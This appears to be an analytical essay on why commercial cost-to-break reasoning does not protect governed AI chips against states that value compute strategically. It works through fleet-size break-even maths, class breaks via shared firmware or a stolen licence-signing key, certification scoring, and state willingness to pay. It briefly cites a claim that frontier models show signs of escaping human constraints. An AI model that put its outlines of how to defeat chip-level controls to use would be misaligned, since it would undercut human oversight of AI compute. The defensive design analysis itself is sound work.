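# Why commercial security economics fails when states value AI compute strategically

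## The commercial rule that a break should cost more than it earns

Makers of secure hardware generally assume that somebody with enough time and money can break into anything they build. They therefore try to make breaking in a bad investment, and a common yardstick for this is the cost to break. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, defined it as the expected cost of finding and exploiting a vulnerability in a system, for whoever can do so most cheaply. Schechter borrowed the idea from cryptographers, who estimate the strength of a cipher by pricing the best tools and techniques an adversary could buy. By that reasoning, a system that costs at least $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money, provided the thief cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

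Schechter also wanted a measurable cost to break. If a tester sells a working exploit for $50,000, the cost to break is at most $50,000, because a criminal could have bought the exploit at that price. For a lower bound, the maker offers a standing reward for every new flaw and repairs each one. Once the reports stop, the maker can claim that a break costs at least as much as the reward. The cryptography company RSA did something like this when it offered up to $200,000 for breaking the keys of its cipher. Neither bound can exceed what somebody is willing to pay. A maker who wanted to show in this way that a chip costs a billion dollars to break would have to offer roughly a billion dollars. The lower bound also assumes that no other buyer outbids the maker for the flaw.

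### One flaw, many targets

The footnote about ten thefts became the subject of a second paper a year later. In *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, Schechter and Smith looked at packaged products, which are software or devices that many organisations install in identical form. They argued that an organisation cannot consider itself safe merely because finding a new flaw would cost a thief more than that organisation has to lose, since the thief can use the same flaw to steal from everyone who uses the product.

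They worked this out first for a thief who robs one victim after another. In lightly changed notation, let ℓ be the loot from one theft, s the chance that a theft succeeds, c the chance of conviction, p the penalty in dollars, and d the chance that a theft exposes the flaw, so that the maker repairs it everywhere. Each theft brings s·ℓ − c·p on average. With probability 1 − d the flaw survives and the thief can go again, and the series 1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + … sums to 1/d. The flaw is therefore worth

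E = (s·ℓ − c·p) / d

and the product has enough security against this thief when the cost to break exceeds E. Take Schechter's $100 of loot, and suppose that every theft succeeds, that nobody gets punished, and that one theft in a hundred exposes the flaw. Then E is $10,000, and the $1,000 barrier that was ample for a single target is ten times too low. Doubling d cuts the value of the flaw in half, which is why Schechter and Smith put so much weight on sharing information about attacks.

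The calculation changes for a thief who automates the attack and hits every target at once, because repairs come too late to matter. Schechter and Smith assume that the thief can lose the whole haul through one failure or arrest, so each extra target adds loot but puts everything already taken at risk. If all targets hold the same loot and each adds the same risk r, expected profit is highest at about 1/(2r) targets. That is about 50 targets at a risk of 1% each, and about 500 at 0.1%, with ten times the expected profit. Identical defences lower r, because a method that gets past one will very probably get past the next.

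### The rule for a fleet of chips

A governed chip is an AI accelerator (a processor specialised for training and running AI models) with built-in mechanisms that report, limit or license its use. Governments could use governed chips to enforce domestic rules on AI, or to check that other states are keeping to a treaty that limits it. The model needs one change to apply to such chips. In the thefts above, the victims own the machines and are glad to repair them, but the likely attacker of a governed chip is its owner, who wants to run it without limits and has no reason to install a repair. The number of times a flaw can be used then depends less on how long it stays secret and more on how many chips the owner holds.

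Call that number n. Let F be the fixed cost of developing the first break, m the marginal cost of repeating it on each further chip, and v the commercial value that a break unlocks per chip. The design is secure in the commercial sense if

F + n·m > n·v

Dividing by n gives F/n + m > v. The fixed cost per chip shrinks as the fleet grows, but the marginal cost does not. If m is at least as large as v, breaking the chips loses money at any scale. If m is smaller than v, the design protects only fleets below a break-even size of F/(v − m), and breaking a larger fleet is profitable.

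A class break is one discovery that defeats every device of the same design at little further cost. It usually exploits a secret or a flaw that all the devices share. Because m falls towards zero, the defence holds only if F > n·v, and the attacker pays F only once. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees for AI chips, describe how this could happen to a fairly sophisticated protection. An enclosure around the chip derives a secret key from its own physical properties, and the key decrypts firmware (low-level software) that the chip needs in order to run. Cutting into the enclosure destroys the key. But the firmware is the same on every chip, so an attacker with one readable copy could get all of them running again, and a rogue employee of the manufacturer could supply that copy.

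### A worked example at current rents

Suppose an owner has 100,000 governed chips, could keep them busy 80 percent of the time, and could earn $2 for each hour of use. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, each chip would bring in about $14,000 and the fleet about $1.4 billion. Suppose also that the first break costs $1 billion to develop and that unlocking each chip costs another $10,000 in work. Unlocking the fleet would then cost $2 billion, so an attack that has to pay for itself within one year would lose about $600 million.

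That result is less reassuring than it looks. The value per chip exceeds the marginal cost by only about $4,000, which puts the break-even fleet at roughly 249,000 chips. An owner who can keep using the chips recovers the $2 billion after about seventeen months. A class break that removed the marginal cost would make the attack profitable in the first year for any fleet above about 71,000 chips.

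The rental price has also changed. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives rents for four Nvidia accelerators, from the H100 of 2022 to the much newer B300, in the week to 28 November 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two measures for mid-October, an index of actual transactions and the median advertised rate. The table applies these prices to the same 100,000 chips at 80 percent use.

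| Price basis | Rent per chip-hour | Yearly value of the fleet | Value minus the $2 billion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round figure | $2.00 | $1.40 billion | −$0.60 billion |
| H100, transactions, October | $2.74 | $1.92 billion | −$0.08 billion |
| H100, late November | $2.95 | $2.07 billion | +$0.07 billion |
| H100, advertised, October | $3.53 | $2.47 billion | +$0.47 billion |
| H200, late November | $6.88 | $4.82 billion | +$2.82 billion |
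| B200, late November | $9.52 | $6.67 billion | +$4.67 billion |
| B300, late November | $10.85 | $7.60 billion | +$5.60 billion |

The attack breaks even at about $2.85 an hour. Two indexes of H100 rents for the same week fall on either side of that threshold, so whether the design counts as secure depends on the index used. These rents are gross of power, cooling, buildings and staff, and running costs of ten cents an hour are enough to make the attack unprofitable again at the late-November H100 rent. If the $2 stands for what the owner keeps after such expenses, it is still usable for an H100 but far too low for the newer chips. To protect 100,000 B200s for a year at gross rent, with the marginal cost unchanged, the first break would have to cost about $5.7 billion instead of $1 billion. A designer fixes F and m when the chip goes into production, but v keeps changing with the market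 for as long as the chip runs.

### How certification schemes score an attack

Nobody certifies a chip by stating its F and m in dollars. The closest practice in regular use is the evaluation of smartcards, the small secure chips in bank cards and passports, under an international framework called the Common Criteria. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out how a laboratory scores each attack it finds. An attack earns points for the time, expertise, confidential product knowledge, number of samples and equipment it requires. It earns extra points if the attacker would need specially unlocked samples or samples whose secrets are already known. The laboratory scores each attack once for "identification", developing and demonstrating it, and again for "exploitation", repeating it on another device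 from a written script. A total of 31 or more puts the attack in the top band, and a product whose easiest attack scores that high counts as resistant to attackers of high potential.

Identification roughly corresponds to F, and exploitation to m. The general Common Criteria method does not separate the two. Smartcard evaluators introduced the distinction because users of their certificates needed to know what happens once somebody publishes an attack script online.

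The scoring explicitly covers class breaks. An attack scores 21 points for identification if it needs more than a month, several kinds of expert, sensitive design information and a machine costing over €200,000, such as a high-end focused ion beam, which cuts and rewires circuits at microscopic scale. If one expert can repeat the attack in just under a week on the same sort of machine, exploitation adds 14 points, and the total of 35 falls in the top band. But if the first attack reveals a master key common to all the cards, ENISA allows no points for exploitation, because the script already contains the key. The total is then 21, two bands lower. *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a set of slides from GlobalPlatform, a standards body for secure chips, likewise describes attacks that scale as "catastrophic".

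However, such a rating has gaps as evidence about a fleet of AI chips. The evaluator adds the two scores, a practice the European guidance adopts from the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024). The sum corresponds to F + m and does not include the number n. The scale also barely distinguishes among the largest efforts. Its highest ordinary band for time begins at four months, and its top price band for a single piece of equipment begins at €200,000, so a laboratory worth a hundred times as much scores hardly any higher. ENISA expects the testing of a new chip to take about three person-months. A certificate therefore reflects what a small, competent team could find in that time, which is good evidence about criminals who attack bank cards but weaker evidence about attackers with larger teams and more time.

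Other versions of the scheme also count the window of opportunity, which is how long and how easily the attacker can access the device. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) includes this factor for sealed equipment, which resembles a protected server more than a bank card does. In the general Common Criteria table that GlobalPlatform reproduces, the factor ranges from zero points for unlimited access to ten for difficult access. An owner attacking chips in its own data centre has unlimited access, so the factor adds zero points to the attack's difficulty rating.

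The American standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140-3, prescribes features instead of scoring the effort an attack takes. Its physical requirements rise through four levels. Level 1 requires little more than production-grade components, and level 2 adds seals or coatings that show traces of tampering. At level 3, the module must erase its secrets when someone opens a cover or door. A level 4 module must detect penetration from any direction and withstand manipulation of its voltage and temperature. A module at a higher level presumably costs more to break, but the standard does not specify how much more.

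In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the level 4 rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. The makers publish little about how the protections work, so outsiders have little basis for an estimate. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, treats FIPS 140-3 as a foundation for enclosures that would guard the weights of advanced models, but notes that the standard's designers did not explicitly include nation-state attackers in its scope.

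### What the inequality takes for granted

Every term in F + n·m > n·v is a sum of money, and the rule holds only for attackers who decide on financial grounds. Schechter and Smith assumed thieves who will not attack if they expect to lose money, and they treated other adversaries separately. Competitors gain from the victim's losses and may be content with one target. Terrorists want the damage itself, whether or not they steal anything, and are likely to think they have less to lose if caught. Schechter and Smith offered no formula for either group.

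The value v is a market price, which depends on the alternatives available to buyers. A company that can rent an unrestricted accelerator for $3 an hour has no reason to pay more than that in total to use one whose restrictions have been broken. If export controls remove that alternative, or an agreement puts every available chip under the same limits, the rental price no longer caps what an hour is worth to a particular buyer. This leaves open how much an hour would be worth to a state with strategic aims.

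An attacker also has to find someone to put up the $1 billion in the example, quietly and before knowing whether the break will work. Few companies could explain that expense to their shareholders or lenders. An attack that looks profitable can therefore fail to find a backer, which gives the defender a margin of safety that the inequality leaves out.

The last assumption is that the law can punish the attacker. Schechter and Smith's formula subtracts the expected penalty from the thief's income, and they considered international jurisdiction the real difficulty in keeping that penalty above zero. For governed chips, the penalty can be the largest term in the calculation. The B200 fleet in the table would earn its owner about $4.7 billion more in a year than the break costs. If the owner runs a one-in-four risk of conviction, a penalty of about $19 billion, counting fines, seized hardware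 and lost business, makes the attack unprofitable again without any change to the chip. Courts can, at least in principle, impose a penalty that large on a very large company, but they have no comparable power over a government that has itself ordered the break.

### How chip-governance designs use the rule

Proposals for governed chips have adopted the rule with little change. Petrie and Aarne write that, for "most actors in most circumstances", getting around the protection should cost more than it brings in, though a system need not withstand every attack. They define cost more broadly than Schechter does. It includes the risk of discovery, and they expect inspections, intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers to supply part of it. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, saying that its short-notice inspections made covert violations more costly. The precedent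 is awkward because the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after signing.

The test covers only "most actors", and Petrie and Aarne's descriptions of likely attackers show which actors it includes and which it leaves out. A company evading domestic rules has to involve few people, because any employee may talk. Random inspections further limit it to tampering that is hard to spot, or to a few chips that it can report as lost. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen's rigged emissions tests, which involved dozens of employees, as one of the larger known deceptions of this kind. They envisage hundreds of specialists working for a state that breaks a treaty secretly, and thousands for one that breaks it openly. They judge that states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, and that the marginal cost per device is difficult to estimate. That leaves this cost, m, unknown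 for states, the attackers for whom it matters most.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, instead quantifies the attacker. The design scatters thousands of small security blocks across a chip. Each block controls an essential operation and stops it unless the block has recently received a valid operating licence, a renewable cryptographic permission. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would occupy less than one percent of an H100. The design aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. Its main adversary is a well-funded non-state organisation, such as a clandestine project with $1 billion, that wants to unlock chips covertly and at scale. A state that attacks openly appears only in the "ambitious" threat model.

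Most of the design is meant to raise the marginal cost. An attacker with a focused ion beam would have to make thousands of precise edits on every chip without damaging the neighbouring circuits, and having done it once would not make the second chip much quicker. Using blocks of several different designs, based on different kinds of cryptography or on none, reduces the chance that a single discovery defeats them all. A class break is also possible outside the chip, because anyone who steals the private key that signs the licences can license every chip that accepts that key. Petrie suggests dividing control of the key among several parties and using different keys for different batches of chips, which limits n for any one theft. It is harder to say how far such measures can keep m high against a state.

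The $1 billion in this threat model is a budget, so the test is somewhat different. Ten thousand chips at $2 an hour and 80 percent use bring in about $140 million a year, and less than $700 million even at the B200's late-November rent. Nobody looking for a profit within the year would spend $1 billion to unlock them. Petrie's adversary must want the compute for some other reason, or for several years, and it stops when it runs out of money. The condition becomes F + n·m > B, where B is the most the attacker can spend. The design in the worked example would narrowly pass, because unlocking 10,000 chips would cost $1.1 billion. Whether it would pass against a state depends entirely on the value chosen for B.

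Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, divides attackers along similar lines, into commercial, non-state and nation-state tiers, and the rule is most convincing for the first. A cloud company under domestic regulation can rent compute elsewhere, answers to investors and courts, and employs people who may report it, so fairly modest hardware may be enough. Accelerators already contain counters that record how much computation they do. Ansari considers these the weakest basis for metering against a hostile owner, but suggests adapting them for domestic use where providers cooperate.

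The rule also works well against smugglers and thieves, because their fleets are small. Someone holding 1,000 stolen chips of the design in the example would have to recover $1 million of fixed cost from each chip, while a B200 earns about $67,000 a year before expenses. This protection weakens as the fleet grows, and fleets of a hundred thousand chips or more belong to large companies, which the law can usually reach, or to governments.

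## How much a state would pay for frontier compute

The rental price of an hour of computing reflects what customers will pay to use or resell it. A state may want the same hour to improve its position relative to other states. If two rivals each double their computing capacity, both can train larger models, but neither gains on the other. If only one does, the gain may be worth far more to it than the rent, and the state that fell behind may be willing to pay more to catch up than any customer would pay for the same capacity.

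Firms can't charge for part of this value, because a government that becomes harder to coerce protects everyone in the country, including people who would not pay for the protection. States can also fear a rival's lead more than they hope to gain one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that analysts since Thucydides have counted uneven growth among the causes of war. States have started preventive wars because they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. A government willing to fight over a shift in power would probably pay more than the market price for chips.

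### From rent to willingness to pay

Suppose that a state wants some strategic outcome and that extra compute raises its chance of getting it from p₀ to p₁. Let B be how much better that outcome is than the alternative, in dollars. The compute then adds p₁·B − p₀·B to what the state can expect, so its willingness to pay, the most it would spend to obtain the compute, is

W = Δp × B

where Δp = p₁ − p₀. The outcome that matters most in this debate is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can secure its aims against all rivals and keep the lead. A state may hope to win such an advantage or to stop a rival from winning one. If the same compute helps with both, the two products add up.

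The formula treats the state as indifferent to risk. A government that thinks of compute as insurance against disaster may pay more than its expected loss, as households do when they insure a home. The formula also leaves out any sanctions or attacks that a break might provoke, which would reduce W.

At $2 an hour, the same fleet of 100,000 governed chips earns about $1.4 billion a year. If B is $3 trillion and Δp is one percent, W is $30 billion, about twenty times the fleet's yearly commercial value. Both inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured either. Per chip, W is $300,000 instead of $14,000, or about $43 an hour instead of $2. The $2 billion break that would lose a company $600 million in its first year would cost this state one-fifteenth of what it was prepared to spend. Some of the twentyfold gap comes from using a low, rounded rent. At the B300's late-November price, the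 fleet earns $7.6 billion a year, and W is only about four times that.

An advantage worth $150 billion a year forever, discounted at five percent a year, has a present value of $3 trillion. That $150 billion is roughly half a percent of American annual output, which is modest for a lasting lead over every rival. If the lead lasted only three years, its present value would be about $410 billion and W would fall to about $4 billion.

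The one percent can be the product of several probabilities. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists three things an adversary of the United States might be unsure of, without attaching numbers to them: whether AI can produce a decisive advantage at all, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would use that advantage against the adversary. Suppose the adversary thinks there is a 20 percent chance that such an advantage is possible and a 50 percent chance that the United States would use it, and that unlocking the fleet would cut the chance of the United States getting it first by ten percentage points. Then Δp is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1, or one percent. If the adversary lowered the 20 percent to 2 percent, W would still be $3 billion, more than the break costs. The break would stop being worth its price only if that first probability fell below about 1.3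 percent.

### How the result moves with its inputs

Because W is a product, a tenfold error in either input changes W tenfold, and tenfold errors in both inputs in the same direction change it a hundredfold. The table varies each input by a factor of ten on either side of a middle value.

| Change in probability (Δp) | B = $0.3 trillion | B = $3 trillion | B = $30 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.03 billion | $0.3 billion | $3 billion |
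| 0.1% | $0.3 billion | $3 billion | $30 billion |
| 1% | $3 billion | $30 billion | $300 billion |

The largest entry is ten thousand times the smallest. The $2 billion break is worth its price in six of the nine cells, and if B is $3 trillion, it is worth its price whenever Δp is above about one in 1,500. A designer cannot narrow the range much by collecting data, because no state has ever gained a decisive advantage through AI.

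The rent in the commercial rule rises in proportion to the number of chips, but Δp need not. A hundred thousand chips may add very little for a state that already runs several million, but a great deal for one that could not otherwise train a frontier model, meaning a model close to the most capable in existence. If the unlocked fleet is still too small to train one, Δp may be close to zero however cheap the break is. To estimate W, a designer therefore has to know what other compute the attacker has.

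B can also be negative. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, might lose control of it, which would be a catastrophe for the winner too. If losing control would do ten times as much harm as a controlled lead would do good, the prize has no net value once the chance of losing control reaches one in eleven, about nine percent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a formal model to show that the smaller the winner's advantage, the less severe the catastrophe has to be for a mutual pause to become rational.

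A government may still leave this danger out of its calculations if it expects its rival to press on regardless, because its own restraint would then do little to reduce the danger. The model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that a player who waits has no effect on the likelihood of global catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

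### The case that advanced AI could be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). It begins with an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI development and each generation speeds up the next. Aschenbrenner argued that during this period, a lead of a few months could be the difference between roughly human-level and substantially superhuman systems. The leader would use that gap to develop new weapons and defences. The resulting military advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents", he wrote in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

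The argument depends mostly on that last step, because nuclear weapons now stop a richer and better-armed state from imposing its will on another great power. Nuclear deterrence depends on a second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Supporters of the argument say AI might remove that ability by finding hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, designing a missile defence that lets nothing through, or disabling an enemy's command networks with cyberattacks. If undersea sensing advanced ten times faster, it would make a century of progress in a decade, while a class of missile submarines stays in service for several decades.

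Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang made a similar claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), comparing the sole owner of a superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large lead in AI could undo the balance that has restrained great-power war since the late 1950s. In a longer essay, Pimpale defines the advantage as the ability to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

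### The case that nuclear forces would survive

Critics doubt that any state could meet that definition. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that AI will give no state a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence. Jim Mitre and colleagues edited the volume for RAND, an American research organisation, and Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Fearon's reasons are mostly practical. The task is enormously complex, and the attacker cannot rehearse it under real conditions. The defender can add decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other means of delivery. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely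 invade a nuclear-armed peer.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about the question in *Foreign Affairs*, reached a similar view in an interview with Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and publishes research on global risks. They consider cyberattacks the most plausible route, because the networks that connect leaders to their weapons are more exposed than a command bunker 700 metres underground, which AI-guided strikes cannot reach. They doubt that an attacker could ever be confident enough to act. Rodriguez reports their view that even a first strike that was 95 percent effective, which would leave 30 warheads from an arsenal of 600, would not change the stakes.

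*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows how large the prize must be to justify a first strike. Let π be the chance that the strike prevents all retaliation and D the damage if it fails. Leaving aside the cost of the attack, the strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (1 − π)·D/π. If D is $100 trillion, an illustrative figure, the prize must be worth more than $5.3 trillion at a 95 percent chance of complete success, and more than about $1 trillion at 99 percent. A prize B of $3 trillion would therefore justify the strike at 99 percent but not at 95, and nobody can test the weapon to learn which estimate is closer. The same paper argues that the race to build AI has no equivalent of a second strike, because the leader would dominate the loser in every domain. Fearon's argument challenges that premise.

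Some researchers also doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive or last long. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that very advanced AI might overwhelm rivals with today's systems yet give no decisive advantage over rivals only slightly behind. They also expect those rivals to consider sabotage or military strikes before the gap grows. Rendall and colleagues report that others think espionage would make any lead short-lived. In a manuscript that Patell and Guest cite as forthcoming, Coates concludes that even a state that alone had powerful AI would be unlikely to gain a decisive advantage, because of the technical conditions required.

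On balance, the sceptics have the stronger argument about disarming a large nuclear power, at least as long as the defender keeps adapting. An attacker needs every part of a complicated plan to work the first time, while a defender needs only a few weapons to survive. But this does not reduce W to the rental price. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will undermine nuclear deterrence, but they accept that if it did, the leader could become unrivalled in its power to threaten and dominate (quoted in 80000_Hours, 2026, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*). A lesser advantage would also be valuable, for example one that helped a state win a conventional war, steal secrets or put economic pressure on its neighbours. And a second-strike capability protects only states that have one, or that trust an ally to use one for them.

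### Why belief sets the budget

A government approves a budget before it knows whether a decisive advantage is possible. Its spending therefore depends on its officials' estimates of Δp and B, and the true values matter only if the officials know them. Even if Fearon's argument is correct, it will not change the spending of a government that has not been persuaded by it.

In the same RAND volume, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders expect a technology to do, so the prospect of an AI-enabled disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack even if such a strike were technically infeasible. Patell and Guest start from the same premise and give an example of how such beliefs form. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.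 The essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes a framework in which both technical progress and beliefs about it affect the risks that countries take when they bring AI into their nuclear forces.

The same governed chip design may end up in many countries, so it has to withstand whichever capable state has the highest estimate of compute's strategic value, even if that estimate is wrong. A state's estimate can also change during the chip's lifetime. A government that regards superintelligence as science fiction when it imports a chip may think otherwise three years later, while the chip is still running with its original protections.

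### What Washington and Beijing appear to believe

American leaders talk about AI as a contest with a single winner. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. The Trump administration called its 2025 strategy *Winning the Race*, and Rendall and colleagues note its declared aim of "global AI dominance". In July 2026 President Trump told CNBC that whoever is number one will win the race (IANS, *Trump says US must win AI race*, 2026). Asked in September whether the industry should slow down, he answered that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, Associated Press, 2026). In December he called the microchip the most powerful weapon in the world,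 according to the Russian outlet Life.ru (*Трамп заявил о превосходстве США над Китаем в сфере искусственного интеллекта*, 2026).

Such statements are easy to make, and "winning" could as easily refer to markets as to military power. Export rules are better evidence, because a government that forbids a sale gives up money. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes new American curbs on AI chips in November, when relations with China were otherwise improving. One rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The United States was thus willing to lose business to limit a rival's access to compute, including compute in other countries.

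But the same government has repeatedly loosened its controls, for instance by allowing Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues read this as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture. Its direct purchases also suggest this. The Pentagon's 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had a ceiling of $200 million for each company, or $800 million in all, less than a thirtieth of the $30 billion in the example. The Stargate programme aims to build $500 billion of data centres, but companies are paying for it and expect to earn the money back.

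The most discussed recent Chinese document is an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). It calls AI a strategic technology that is profoundly reshaping the international balance of power. It also warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. In the formula, the belief that AI is strategic raises B, while the warning about losing control lowers it.

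It is unclear how closely the essay reflects policy. In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs also cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that it does not call for a slowdown. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies have come to take artificial general intelligence seriously, but not superintelligence. This matters for W because most arguments for a decisive advantage depend on superintelligence.

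The commentator Zhou Li (周力, 2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, writes that all the major powers see AI as a key to the commanding heights of future development, and that the United States treats it as an important tool of national security. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column in Singapore's *Straits Times*, argues that Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using the technology to tear society apart. Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. The lack of public signs is weak evidence about what the Chinese leadership would pay in private, because secret programmes would not show up in public speeches.

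The agreements on AI that Trump and Xi Jinping reached in late 2026 do not show how much either leader would spend to get ahead. After their September talks, the White House said they had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, even as their countries compete for supremacy in the technology, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The November agreement shows that the leaders associate AI with military power.

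### If leaders mainly want growth

Much of the evidence fits a simpler explanation, that governments want AI because they expect it to make their countries richer. After telling CNBC that AI was "bigger than the internet", Trump talked about power stations and the billions of dollars companies were investing. At the November summit in Shenzhen, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The *Qiushi* essay calls for AI to strengthen the real economy, and criticises both repeated rounds of unilateral export controls and stretching the idea of national security to cover AI. Zhou writes that the European Union has set up a €20 billion fund for large AI computing centres, while only 13 percent of its companies use AI.

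A state with these priorities would pay closer to market prices, though it could still go well above them. A company counts only the income it receives from a chip, while a government also benefits when other firms become more productive and pay more tax. If every dollar of rental value produced two more dollars elsewhere in the economy, the fleet in the example would be worth about $4.2 billion a year to the state, still twice the cost of the break. Such a state would also have more reason to hesitate, because it could buy or rent unrestricted chips if anyone would offer them, and trade sanctions would damage the growth it wanted.

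The public record from 2025 and 2026 fits this economic motive at least as well as it fits a belief in decisive advantage, and it gives little sign that either government already values each additional batch of 100,000 chips at $30 billion. But a government can hold both motives, and assigning even a small probability to decisive advantage raises W. A government that is 95 percent sure AI is only an economic technology can still assign a five percent chance to decisive advantage, and the earlier calculation required little more than one percent.

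### A very large valuation is still finite

There is a limit to what a state would pay, so B is finite even when the stakes are described as national survival or permanent domination. If B were infinite, any Δp above zero would justify any expense, and a government would have to spend its whole budget on unlocking a single chip if that chip improved its chances at all. The same would be true of every other project with some tiny effect on the outcome, so the government could not choose among them. Real governments divide limited money between chips, power stations, armies and pensions, and a government that placed infinite value on its lead would not have sold H200s to its main rival for ordinary commercial gain.

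Alternatives also limit what a state will pay to unlock governed chips. If smugglers could supply the same computing power for $10 billion, a state that valued it at $30 billion would pay no more than $10 billion to unlock the chips. Building its own chip factories or stealing a finished model could cap the price in the same way, although each gives the state something slightly different and takes a different amount of time. Strong export controls and good security at AI companies make these alternatives more expensive, so they raise the amount a state would rationally spend on breaking the chips it already has.

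AI itself can also raise the limit. Patell and Guest observe that if powerful AI brings massive economic growth, sums that look very large now may later seem trivial. A government that expects a lead in AI to multiply its national income has reason to borrow against that income now. If its estimate of B rose tenfold, from $3 trillion to $30 trillion, then W at a Δp of one percent would be $300 billion, or 150 times the cost of the break in the example.

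## What past state programmes spent to acquire strategic technology

The $30 billion in the earlier example came from multiplying two guesses. Budgets that governments have approved are better evidence of what a state will spend. The comparison is still loose, because nobody has published the cost of a state's attack on a governed chip and most of the large programmes on record built technology rather than defeating its security.

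### RAND's billion-dollar attacker

The usual scale for measuring a well-funded attacker comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how to prevent theft of AI models' learned parameters. It has five levels. An attack at the lowest level is comparable to one amateur working for several days with up to $1,000. The fourth level assumes 100 people with varied skills, a year and up to $10 million, and the leading cyber powers can mount more than 100 such operations annually. At the fifth level, 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public work for several years with up to $1 billion. RAND reserves this level for the most capable states' few highest-priority operations. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the same five levels.

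The $1 billion is the budget for one operation, on top of infrastructure and access that the state has built up over decades, so it is not a ceiling on what a state would spend to break a protection. RAND points out that the marginal cost of an attack is much lower for such a state than the full cost of developing the capability, because the state can reuse the capability. A government that already runs a chip-analysis laboratory would pay mainly for staff time and samples.

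RAND also asked experts how likely each kind of attack was to succeed. They gave a top-level operation a 40 to 60 percent chance of getting through physical hardware security, and a fourth-level operation 20 to 40 percent. They put a top-level operation's chance of bribing or recruiting an insider above 80 percent. The experts disagreed more about the two highest levels than about the lower three. Their estimates were also for outsiders stealing secretly from a company, whereas a state attacking chips in its own data centres has no guards to evade.

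If each $1 billion attempt had a 50 percent chance of success and failures were independent, the chance that at least one of four attempts would succeed is about 94 percent, for at most $4 billion. Independence is a generous assumption, because several teams attacking the same chip could all fail for the same reason.

### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

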